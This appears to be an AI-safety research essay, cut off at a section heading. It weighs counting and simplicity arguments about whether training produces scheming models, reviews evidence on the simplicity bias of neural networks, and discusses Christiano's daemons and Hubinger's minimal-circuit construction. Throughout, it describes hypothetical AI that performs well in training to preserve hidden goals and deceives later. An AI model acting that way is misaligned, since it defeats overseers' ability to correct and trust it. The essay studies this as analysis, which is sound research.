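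With suitably scaled settings, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse. By the same reasoning, they should generalise worse, since they can represent more functions and most of those are bad. Networks can learn these bad functions, because researchers have deliberately trained some that fit the training data and fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent is nothing like picking at random from the functions that fit. They think the hazy argument fails too, because one could equally argue that networks will overfit since there are many ways to do so. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

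Carlsmith replied with another example about Bob, in which Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob went golfing. Counting venues would have wrongly predicted that he went to the cinema, but that is little reason to change one's guess about where he had dinner. Similarly, the fact that models generalise lowers the probability of scheming only if it shows that training has a bias that also works against schemers. A schemer isn't obviously an overfitter, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. This reply seems right. The addition example refutes the general step from numbers of functions to probabilities, but it doesn't show which models training favours.

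### Equal probability for which options?

Both counting arguments use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some of them. Belrose and Pope reject the principle. They say it works for coins and dice because people make them that way. It fails even for a die if the outcomes are the angles at which the die could come to rest, since dice almost never end up balanced on a corner. And if the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

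The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain other variables. That might justify counting goals if an AI's goals explain its behaviour, but Belrose and Pope deny that they do.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against indifference. The paradox concerns the probability that a randomly chosen chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle.

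- If one picks two random points on the circumference and joins them, the probability is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point on a random radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If one picks a random point inside the circle and makes it the chord's midpoint, the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand's question about the length of a random chord has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is picked, because each method spreads probability evenly over something different. Likewise, according to the post, when a complicated network is described only by its goal, the apparent proportions may come from the description, just as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

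One commenter objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because almost none of the many ways to divide up the possible minds gives a large share to minds that value human happiness. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs. This doesn't imply that intelligent animals rarely have legs, because a selection process can easily favour legs.

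The commenter also asked about a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone willing to take it has some probability in mind, however uncertain they feel. Carlsmith made a similar point in response to Belrose and Pope. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, it is natural to start by giving each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. The post's author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how training works. This is more plausible than the view that counting provides no evidence.

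### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that a sound counting argument counts programs or parameter settings rather than functions, and that many of these compute the same function. He illustrated this with an exercise about data points on a line. A great many programs continue the line, because one can take the shortest and add comments or other material that has no effect. Counting functions would instead give one way to continue the line and a vast number of ways to memorise the points and do something else afterwards.

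In the addition example, Belrose and Pope note that writing down one complete mapping takes about 179 megabytes, or 1.43 billion bits. A memory of that size could hold either a table of answers or a program followed by unused bits. A table that fits the training data must have the right answers in 992 places, at about 14.3 bits each, which fixes roughly 14,200 bits and leaves the rest free. A program that adds might fix 1,000 bits. Each free bit doubles the number of ways to fill the memory, so there are about 2^13,200 times as many ways to fill it with the adding program as with a table that fits. Counting ways to fill the memory therefore predicts generalisation on this task, whereas counting mappings predicts overfitting.

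A program that needs L bits of an N-bit memory leaves N − L bits free, so 2^(N−L) of the 2^N possible ways to fill the memory encode that program, a share of 2^−L. Counting therefore gives the program the same weight as the simplicity prior does.

In a later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes counting and simplicity arguments as equivalent. A list of every possible goal, starting with "aardvark" and "abacus", is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness" if random bits can fill in the goal. If the goal takes up 20 bits, a model that must be helpful has all 20 fixed and a schemer has none, so there are about a million schemers for every helpful model.

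This calculation counts only the bits fixed by the goal, but a schemer's other machinery fixes bits too. One critic of Carlsmith's report illustrated this with a hypothetical image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, erases it and then draws the picture the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, but drawing any of them requires particular parameter values, and far more networks have early layers that do nothing in particular. If the reasoning from a long-term goal to good behaviour in training fixes 30 bits, the schemer's 20-bit lead becomes a 10-bit deficit.

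Hubinger answered that other models need specifications that a schemer does not. For example, a model that directly aims to do well in training needs a specification of what doing well means, which a schemer can work out from its goal. Byrnes adds that anyone discussing powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the rarity of those abilities among random networks no longer matters. He concedes that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. The dispute is about how many bits each kind of model fixes in a real network, which nobody has measured.

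Belrose made the same complaint. She sees no reason to expect results about programs on a universal machine to hold for networks trained by gradient descent. She says it is an empirical claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than honest models, and that it could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that it would be good to count over the network's own parameters, but said people don't understand them well enough to do it.

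Hubinger's earlier talk also gave grounds for the criticism, because it said there was essentially only one model whose goals match its developers' exactly. This can't be a count of parameter settings, because even a single function corresponds to a huge number of them. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives a new setting that computes the same function. Hubinger's correction does answer the overfitting parallel, but it requires a count that nobody has done, in place of one that anyone can do.

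### Whether any reasonable weighting will do

Others in the debate hope to avoid choosing a measure. In the later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reviewer lowered their rating of the overfitting point from +9 to +1 after reading Byrnes. The reviewer still wondered what counting contributes once simpler goals get more weight. Counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong.

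Another commenter replied that one can weight each option by its probability, and that every weighting that seems reasonable puts most of the weight on goals that differ from human values. The reviewer asked why this wouldn't also rule out things that deep learning does well, such as training language models that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't include. The reviewer also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although astronomically many strange rules would have fitted those episodes equally well.

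Byrnes doesn't think the game is a good test, because its agents are far too limited to scheme. A capable schemer could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so moving the coin would not expose it. This is a fair objection to using the game as evidence about schemers, but it doesn't support the claim about every reasonable weighting. That claim is safe only when the weightings agree by a wide margin. Any ordinary programming language makes addition shorter than a table of 992 unrelated answers, but switching between two ordinary languages reversed the order of CDT and EDT.

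### When "simple" just means "likely"

If a counting argument weights hypotheses by simplicity, it needs an independent definition of simplicity. Belrose and Pope pose a dilemma about how to define it. One could define "simple" as having a short description in an efficient language, meaning one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. But this is equivalent to Carlsmith's trivial simplicity and can't be used to predict which hypotheses are likely. The alternative is to study the inductive biases of real training, by theory or experiment. That would give simplicity a meaning independent of likelihood, but intuitions about which goals or rules are simple would no longer settle anything.

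They also offer a simplicity argument that training should prefer overfitting. Outside the training set, an overfitting network can do something very simple, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated.

This parody is weaker than the one about counting. As Carlsmith pointed out, a program that fits the training data and then switches to a completely different function isn't simple. It would need a way to get the training examples right, a test for whether an example belongs to the training set, and an instruction for everything else. A program that just adds needs only the first part. The parody works only if one leaves part of the program out of its length, which is easy to do when nobody has written the program out. The dilemma is a more serious objection, and it applies directly to decision procedures. To say which of two languages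 describes what networks learn more efficiently, one would already have to know whether training tends to produce CDT or EDT.

### Ten problems and 1,024 patterns

We can describe a decision procedure by its answers. Suppose there are ten types of problem on which CDT and EDT disagree, including the twin prisoner's dilemma and the case of the parasite and the kitten. A network gives either the causal or the evidential answer to each type, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns. One is causal throughout, one is evidential throughout, and the other 1,022 are mixtures.

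If every pattern is equally likely, the probability of a mixture is 99.8%. The odds against CDT are 1,023 to one, so counting does not support the claim that training will produce it. Plain counting also implies, as in the overfitting argument, that a network never generalises from one type of problem to another. If it has given the causal answer to nine types, two patterns remain, and the probability that it gives the causal answer to the tenth is still one half.

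Counting programs gives a different result. Imagine a 12-bit memory that works as follows:

- If the first bit is 0, the network gives the causal answer everywhere and ignores the other 11 bits.
- If the first two bits are 10, it gives the evidential answer everywhere and ignores the other 10 bits.
- If the first two bits are 11, the other 10 bits list its answers one by one.

Of the 4,096 ways to fill this memory, 2,049 are causal throughout, 1,025 are evidential throughout and 1,022 are mixed. (Each of the first two numbers includes one list that happens to give the same answer ten times.) The causal and evidential cases together now get three quarters of the probability. If a network has given nine causal answers, the tenth will be causal in 2,049 cases out of 2,050.

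CDT is ahead of EDT here only because its code is one bit shorter. Swapping the two codes would put EDT ahead by the same margin. The design also leaves out mixtures that have short descriptions, such as "evidential with copies of oneself, causal otherwise", and adding codes for those would lower the probability of both pure rules.

One could also follow the example of Bob's restaurants and divide the probability by theory.

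| Options given equal probability | Always causal | Always evidential | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,024 patterns | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| The 4,096 ways to fill the memory | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Three theories (causal, evidential, mixed) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Small changes to the lists change these numbers again, even with no new facts about networks. Listing the action-evidential and policy-evidential versions of EDT separately gives four theories and cuts the causal share to 25%. Splitting the twin game into one type played for points and another played for money gives eleven types and 2,048 patterns, which halves the share of the purely causal pattern.

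Training on relevant examples could easily overcome even the most lopsided of these counts. Odds of about a thousand to one amount to only a 10-bit advantage, which several hundred such examples could cancel.

The hazy version of the argument survives in a modest form. A network can be causal about some problems and evidential about others in many ways, so a forecast that considers only pure CDT and pure EDT omits a possibility that deserves real weight. But the count doesn't establish how much. The 99.8% figure assumes that the ten answers are independent, which is itself a claim about how networks learn. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure how often training produces each pattern, or at least how much of a network's parameter space each pattern occupies, which they have estimated for some simple functions.

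## What is known about the simplicity bias of network training

The simplest way to look for a bias towards short descriptions is to set an untrained network's parameters at random many times and record which function the network computes each time. If some functions come up far more often than others, the architecture is biased towards them before any training. A theorem about programs gives a reason to expect the frequent functions to be simple.

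### An upper limit on probability

Suppose a universal machine runs random bits as its program. The probability P(x) of an output x is then tied to its Kolmogorov complexity K(x):

2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

Here c does not depend on x. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x). Leonid Levin proved the right-hand inequality, which means that no output can be much more probable than its shortest program alone would make it.

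An ordinary neural network is not a universal machine. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers other maps, such as the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes. A short program can run through all the inputs to such a map, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give shorter code words to the more probable ones. An output with probability P gets a code word of about log2(1/P) + 1 bits, so anything that takes up 1/1,024 of the inputs has a description of about 11 bits. Since nobody can compute K exactly, researchers replace it with an estimate from a compression method and write the limit for a function f as

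P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

This argument shows that probable functions are simple, but it no longer sets a lower limit on the probability of a simple function, because a network can't run every short program. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* covers all 2^24 parameter settings of a perceptron with seven binary inputs. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, has probability zero here even though one line of code can compute it, because no single threshold on a weighted sum can.

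Dingle and colleagues expect an output's probability to be fairly close to its upper limit if the output was produced by randomly sampled inputs. In a model of circadian rhythms, most such outputs had probabilities within a factor of 10 or 100 of the limit. They don't expect this for outputs chosen in other ways, so the expectation doesn't cover CDT and EDT, which philosophers did not find by sampling networks. Even a factor of 10 to 100 would leave each procedure's probability uncertain by three to seven bits. If CDT is 10 bits shorter than EDT and a is 1, CDT's limit is 1,024 times as high as EDT's. But if EDT's probability is at its limit and CDT's is 20 bits below its own, EDT is 1,024 times as probable as CDT.

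### What random networks compute

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured the bias on functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. They drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and estimated each resulting function's complexity from how well its string of answers compresses.

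The probability that the network computed a particular function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, K. With small initial weights, it fell about as fast as 2^−K, which almost exactly offset the growth in the number of functions as K increased. A particular 20-bit function was then about a thousand times as probable as a particular 30-bit one, but there are about a thousand times as many 30-bit functions, so the network was about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one.

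Even a bias this strong doesn't make the shortest rule the likely outcome. It makes a particular short rule more likely than a particular longer one, but there are many longer rules, and together they keep a large share of the probability. Training data eliminate most complex functions, because few of them fit, but can't eliminate a complex rule that fits as well as a simple one.

Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias to test whether it was responsible for good generalisation. In networks with an S-shaped activation function called tanh, drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide made complex functions much more common. The simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but complex functions were so numerous that the network usually computed one of them.

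The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, using 1,000 random starting points for each target function. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias did much worse on the other 64 inputs and tended to learn functions more complex than the target. The network with the stronger bias usually did well, though the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both networks did badly. Picking uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training inputs does no better than chance on the other inputs.

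These results are good evidence that a bias towards simple functions exists and helps networks generalise. They also show that its strength depends on developers' choices. With ReLU, another common type of unit, changing the width of the initial distribution hardly affected the bias.

### How closely training follows random sampling

The bias of trained networks may differ from that of random ones, because training doesn't draw parameters at random until some fit the data. In an early comparison, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different random starting points, stopping each copy once it got every training example right. They counted how often each function appeared on the test inputs and compared these counts with how often the same functions would appear among random parameter settings that fit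 the training data. They reported that the two frequencies agree to a first approximation across many data sets and architectures.

Carlsmith brought this work into the scheming debate in *Simplicity arguments*, where he cites it together with the Levin bound but says he hasn't investigated it in depth.

Later results conflict on how good the approximation is. Peleg and Hein (2024) guessed parameters until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than ones trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a sampling technique from molecular dynamics, and found that typical networks that fit the data often generalised at least as well as trained ones.

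Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain the conflict by the amount of data. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which allowed them to estimate how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy. These are their results for one network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical network that fits | Test accuracy after gradient descent | Gap |
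|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap generally narrowed with more data across three architectures and two data sets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent adds an important bias of its own when data are scarce, while the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Their networks are small and unusual, so the figures won't apply to language models. The result is still a reason for caution in arguments about decision procedures, because ordinary tasks provide almost no data on how to treat a copy of oneself, and random sampling may be least reliable as a guide to training where data are scarcest.

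Theory also shows that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of deep networks, most solutions that fit the training data generalise poorly if the network is wide enough relative to its depth.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the starting bias survives training by training an image classifier many times, varying only the size of its random initial weights. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every version got at least 99.5% of the training images right. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the spread essentially unchanged. With Adam, an optimiser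 that adapts the step size for each parameter, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of ordinary gradient descent removed it.

The well-tuned version also reached 94.2% accuracy, so a network can lose its dependence on the initial weights and still generalise. Because of this loss, measuring random networks isn't enough to establish the bias of a particular training run. The optimiser, learning rate and batch size can all change that bias, and none of them appears in a comparison of two programs' lengths.

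### How much parameter space a trained network occupies

Another approach is to measure how much a trained network's parameters can change without changing its behaviour. A larger region of parameters that produce the same behaviour corresponds to a shorter description, because a region with probability 2^−n under random initialisation takes n bits to specify in a language defined by the architecture.

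Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the size of these regions by moving away from a trained network in random directions until its outputs changed by more than a small amount. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the probability of randomly sampling a network in the region at about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. The region shrank during training, as one would expect if the network was taking in information.

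A 10-bit difference between two decision procedures would be less than a hundred-millionth of that total, far too small for the method to detect. Scherlis and Belrose report that the basic estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Their improved version is more accurate, but they don't know how close it comes to the true value.

The method can detect larger differences, such as those between ordinary networks and networks deliberately trained to generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made these "poisoned" networks by adding a reward for wrong answers on held-out examples. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* reports that the poisoned networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary networks scored 98.5%. The bad solutions were close in parameter space to the good ones that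 ordinary training found, so distance doesn't explain why ordinary training didn't reach them.

Volume in parameter space may explain the simplicity bias. Scherlis and Belrose poisoned an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. For much of training, it occupied a larger region than the normal version, but it ended up in a smaller one after starting to overfit around step 30,000. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, poisoned networks by adding mislabelled images to the training set, and found that about 3% was enough to shrink the region noticeably.

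But the same study shows that larger regions don't always contain better solutions. Fan and colleagues took networks trained on all of MNIST and measured how far their parameters could move while the networks still fit a small fraction of the images. These networks occupied much smaller regions than networks trained on that fraction alone, yet generalised far better. With little data, training ended in a large region of poor solutions, and more data were needed to rule it out. In two other tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, training sometimes ended in regions smaller than the alternatives, so volume didn't reliably predict where training would end.

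Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not amount to sampling in proportion to volume and fit. They favour a weaker version in which volume governs the choice between separate regions but not what happens inside each one. The strongest description-length arguments require each extra bit to halve a procedure's probability exactly. The weaker version allows a real simplicity bias but does not guarantee that exact relationship.

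The poisoned networks are also a poor model for the choice between CDT and EDT. A poisoned network needs extra machinery to fail, whereas CDT and EDT both systematically extend ordinary good choices to new cases. Evidence that training tends not to produce poisoned networks therefore doesn't indicate whether it is more likely to produce CDT or EDT.

### The bias depends on the architecture and the data

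Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have their own biases. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares them with simpler multilayer networks on noisy parity tasks, describes earlier work in which transformers favoured simple functions so strongly that researchers could construct data sets the transformers failed to learn. It also mentions networks with specially designed units that favour complex functions. The claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore a generalisation about common designs, and a prediction about a particular model needs evidence about its design.

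Developers usually apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates small weights more directly to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and can therefore run any program. He proves that the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute a function, in suitable units, approaches K / log2 K as the function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows. Weight decay therefore favours short programs, at least if training finds the best possible solution.

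The theorem can't be used to rank two rules of similar length. For a function with a complexity of a billion bits, the formula gives about 33 million units of weight. At any finite length, the theorem allows an error of a tenth of a percent, which here would be 33,000 units. The theorem also doesn't describe how training moves through parameter space. When Musat looked at random weights instead of the best ones, he couldn't recover the simplicity prior. As the random networks became very wide, either almost none had small total weight or almost none produced any output.

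The features a network relies on also depend on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a hypothesis and the length of the data when compressed using that hypothesis. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks first relied on simple shortcuts and moved to more complex features as data increased, in the same order as an ideal compressor. This supports the earlier calculation that a modest number of relevant examples can offset an advantage in description length. It also implies that a preference measured with one amount of data may not hold with another.

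### From functions to decision procedures

These experiments all identify a function by its outputs on a fixed list of inputs, so two procedures that give the same outputs on that list count as the same function, even if they work differently. If the list contains only ordinary tasks, CDT and EDT count as the same function, and measuring its probability cannot show which of the two is more likely.

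Adding cases where the two rules disagree turns them into different functions, but the measured complexity of those functions may still have little to do with the length of the rules. For example, the 128 inputs in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues could stand for 128 decisions, eight of which are games against a copy. If the network learns the other 120 answers in training, 2^8 = 256 functions remain possible, including one that outputs "defect" in all eight games and one that outputs "cooperate" in all eight. If 0 means "defect" and 1 means "cooperate", the defecting string will probably compress better when most of the 120 ordinary answers are 0, and the cooperating string when most are 1. Which string compresses better therefore depends on which answer was more common in training, and working it out requires no comparison of causal and evidential reasoning.

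A real network that has usually earned reward for cooperative-looking answers might cooperate with a copy because that continues a familiar pattern. An observer could then mistake a simplicity bias over answers for evidence that EDT is the simpler procedure.

The size of the tasks is a further limitation. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but they had to use a different measure of complexity for these. Their results address only why large networks generalise at all, which they distinguish from why some generalise better than others. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias already present at initialisation.

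### The pretrained model as the effective prior

Developers build an AI agent by first training a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then training it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The later stages start from the pretrained model rather than from random weights, so the pretrained model is the relevant prior for those stages. Its training text already included philosophers' defenses of both answers to Newcomb's problem, along with much fiction, economics and ordinary conversation about choices.

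Pretraining does not clearly favor the shorter procedure. To predict what the defenders of each theory will write next, a model needs to represent both lines of reasoning. Leaving one out would shorten the description somewhat but make the predictions worse. Later training stages therefore start with a model that tends to use each kind of reasoning in different contexts, and these tendencies depend on the pretraining text as well as the architecture. Two models with identical architectures could start those stages with opposite tendencies if one were trained mostly on the writing of causal decision theorists and the other mostly on that of their critics.

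A common form of reinforcement learning makes the role of this prior explicit. It rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For a given prompt, the best possible trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays where it started. Suppose a pretrained model gives the evidential answer 80% of the time and the causal answer 20% of the time. Its odds are four to one, which is a lead of two bits, and training that rewards both answers equally would leave that lead unchanged. A programmer's count of the symbols in each theory doesn't enter the calculation.

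Real training only approximates this. Updates on one kind of prompt affect answers to others, so a model might change how it plays against copies after training only on software tasks. Description length could matter here, because the change that best fits the new tasks may be a small adjustment to the existing network. But the relevant length is that of the adjustment, which may only slightly strengthen an existing tendency.

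### A measurement that would bear on decision procedures

The 2020 experiment could be adapted to test the argument. Researchers would train many small networks on decision problems where CDT and EDT give the same answer, until all of them performed equally well, then test them on problems where the theories disagree. They could then estimate the probability of each pattern of answers from its frequency, instead of inferring it from description length. They would need to vary how strongly an act is correlated with the copy's choice, since a network that always cooperates may not be following EDT.

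A modest number of runs could distinguish between the two accounts of how a shorter description helps. If training behaved like a literal simplicity prior and one procedure were 28 bits shorter, the other would appear about once in 268 million runs. Finding both procedures several times in the first 50 runs would rule that out. For a 10-bit difference, it would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer procedure at least once. That is feasible for small networks, since the original experiment used at least ten thousand.

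If one procedure dominated, researchers would still have to show that its length was the reason. They could present the same problems in two formats, one listing causes and effects and the other listing how often events occur together. Changing the format should make a different procedure short, as changing the language did for the programs. If the same procedure dominated in both formats, something other than length would probably be responsible.

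For language models, the comparison would have to start from pretrained networks. Researchers could pretrain several copies of a model on text that differed only in its discussions of decision theory, then give them all the same further training on ordinary tasks. Each version would need several runs because random seeds can affect both pretraining and later training, as Das and colleagues note. If the models' choices in twin games followed their pretraining text, the content of that text would predict their decision procedures better than the length of either theory.

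## Speed and minimal circuits

Training might favour procedures that take little computation, whether or not it also favours short descriptions. Alignment researchers have studied this possibility mainly because it might prevent deception. Their arguments are about what reasoning a compact or fast system would leave out, so they also bear on whether it would leave out the reasoning that distinguishes CDT from EDT.

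### Why extra deliberation costs gates

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit for a problem could contain an agent with aims of its own. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The search might find an agent that predicts well only because it has realised that good predictors survive. In different conditions, the agent might make whatever predictions serve its goals. Christiano calls such an agent a daemon. He is fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff's prior, which places no limit on computation, but he suspects that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves one.

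He reasons that if a daemon's deliberation about whether to predict well always ends in "yes", a smaller circuit could leave out the deliberation. For example, suppose 1,000 gates solve the problem, another 50 compute whether to cooperate, and a final gate passes on the solution only if the answer is "yes". If the answer is "yes" for every input in the task, deleting the 50 gates and the final gate changes no output, so the 1,051-gate circuit was not the smallest.

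The deletion is easy here because the deliberation is separate from the problem-solving. Christiano notes that in a real circuit the two could be tangled together or even cryptographically obfuscated. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon's circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. A smaller circuit might still exist, but nobody could prove it in the obvious way, by showing how to build it. Christiano also lacked a precise definition of a daemon.

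The same pruning would affect decision procedures. CDT and EDT recommend the same act on ordinary tasks, so gates that detect correlations the act doesn't cause never change the output, and the smallest circuit for those tasks would omit them. The circuit's behaviour towards a copy of itself would then depend on the remaining gates, none of which would have been kept for its effect in cases where CDT and EDT disagree.

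### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the answer to Christiano's question may be yes, because the smallest circuit for a varied enough task may have to learn. He describes tasks as Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states, the actions available in them, rules for how actions lead to new states, and rewards. A policy chooses an action in every state, and it counts as deceptive on a task if some state of that task triggers deceptive behaviour. The construction has four steps:

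1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might each ask for an image to be classified according to the training data supplied with it.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single large one by taking their disjoint union, which contains all their states and keeps each task's states separate. Each run starts in one of the original tasks at random and stays there, with the same actions and rewards as before.
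4. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the circuit from step 1, so it is deceptive too.

Step 4 follows from how the average works. Suppose there are n equally likely tasks, and J_i(π) is the expected total reward of policy π on task i. The expected total reward on the combined task is

J(π) = (J_1(π) + … + J_n(π)) / n

Step 1 already required this average to reach a certain level, so the same circuits pass both tests. The smallest circuit that passes is therefore the same for both.

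Hubinger concludes that if there are natural tasks for which the fastest solution is some form of machine learning, and if that learning produces a deceptive policy on at least one of them, then there is a single natural task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. He finds the first condition plausible because people use machine learning for such tasks. He supports the second with the argument that a search for simple policies is likely to find ones with simple goals, and most simple goals differ from what the designers wanted.

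Christiano's intuition fails here because the fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest policy. Suppose a learner tests every candidate policy of a chosen length. One 10-bit policy works and takes 1,000 steps to run, and one 20-bit policy works and takes 10 steps. Testing all 1,024 ten-bit candidates for 1,000 steps each takes about a million steps. Testing all 1,048,576 twenty-bit candidates takes about 10.5 million, even if the learner stops each one after 10 steps. Finding and running the slower policy therefore takes fewer total steps unless the learner runs the policy more than about 9,600 times.

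In this example, selecting the learner for speed makes it favor short descriptions in what it learns. A safety property that holds for the fastest circuit may not hold for the policies that circuit finds, a problem Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee." His later post *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) adds that simplicity priors may have the same problem, because the simplest search may use a different measure of simplicity from the process that selected it.

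### Would the smallest circuit learn anything?

One commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* objected that the reason for removing deliberation is also a reason for removing learning. Engineers train image classifiers because they can't write good ones by hand, but the smallest circuit doesn't depend on what anyone knows how to write. It could contain a finished policy for each task and nested conditions that select one. At the extreme, it could be a giant lookup table with the right output for every input.

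Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of problems, while a learner stays the same size. If each finished policy takes 1,000 gates and a learner takes a million, storing the policies uses fewer gates for fewer than 1,000 tasks, and learning uses fewer for more than 1,000. As an example, he thought it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, given enough possible functions. The commenter accepted that a table can't handle unlimited inputs, but expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than learning.

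This exchange doesn't settle whether the first condition holds. Hubinger doesn't prove that a learner would be smaller than a compact set of heuristics on any natural set of tasks. Compact heuristics are a stronger competitor than a plain table, which eventually becomes too large.

The lookup table also shows that the smallest circuit and the fastest one can differ. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, which measures how long it takes if its gates can work in parallel. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that a lookup table can compute any function of n inputs at depth n, but its size grows exponentially with n. A table for 30 yes/no inputs has about a billion entries, yet a signal passes through only about 30 gates. Minimising depth therefore favours tables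 despite their size, which minimising the number of gates would penalise heavily.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, lists four measures of speed: a program's average running time, its maximum running time, the number of gates in a circuit, and the circuit's depth. Running time also depends on the machine. The review uses the textbook problem of checking whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by equally many ones. The method it describes for a machine with one tape takes about N log N steps for a string of length N. A machine with two tapes can copy the zeros to the second tape and match them against the ones in about N steps. An argument that one decision procedure is faster than another therefore has to specify the machine, as an argument about description length does.

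*Exorcizing the speed prior* (2018) defends a version of Christiano's intuition for programs. Under a speed prior that counts each doubling of running time as one extra bit, a brute-force search for an unknown 100-bit answer takes about 2^100 steps, which counts as 100 extra bits. Storing the answer also takes 100 bits, so the search has no advantage. A commenter replied that some searches are much faster than brute force. For example, the standard elimination method solves 100 linear equations in 100 yes/no unknowns in about 100^3 steps, or a million. That adds only about 20 bits, plus the fixed length of the method. Whether a fast system stores its answers or works them out therefore depends on whether the problem has structure that an efficient method can use.

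The 2022 review notes that a speed penalty might also affect the learner inside a network. The learner tests and runs policies using the network's own computation, so slow policies add to the total. The effect is strong only if running the chosen policy accounts for much of that total, as it would after the 9,600 uses in the example. The review also describes attempts to design a penalty that passes from each level of search to the next. One attempt allows only tree-shaped circuits, in which no gate can send its output to two places, but such circuits seem too limited to solve interesting problems.

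### Replacing deception with evidential choice

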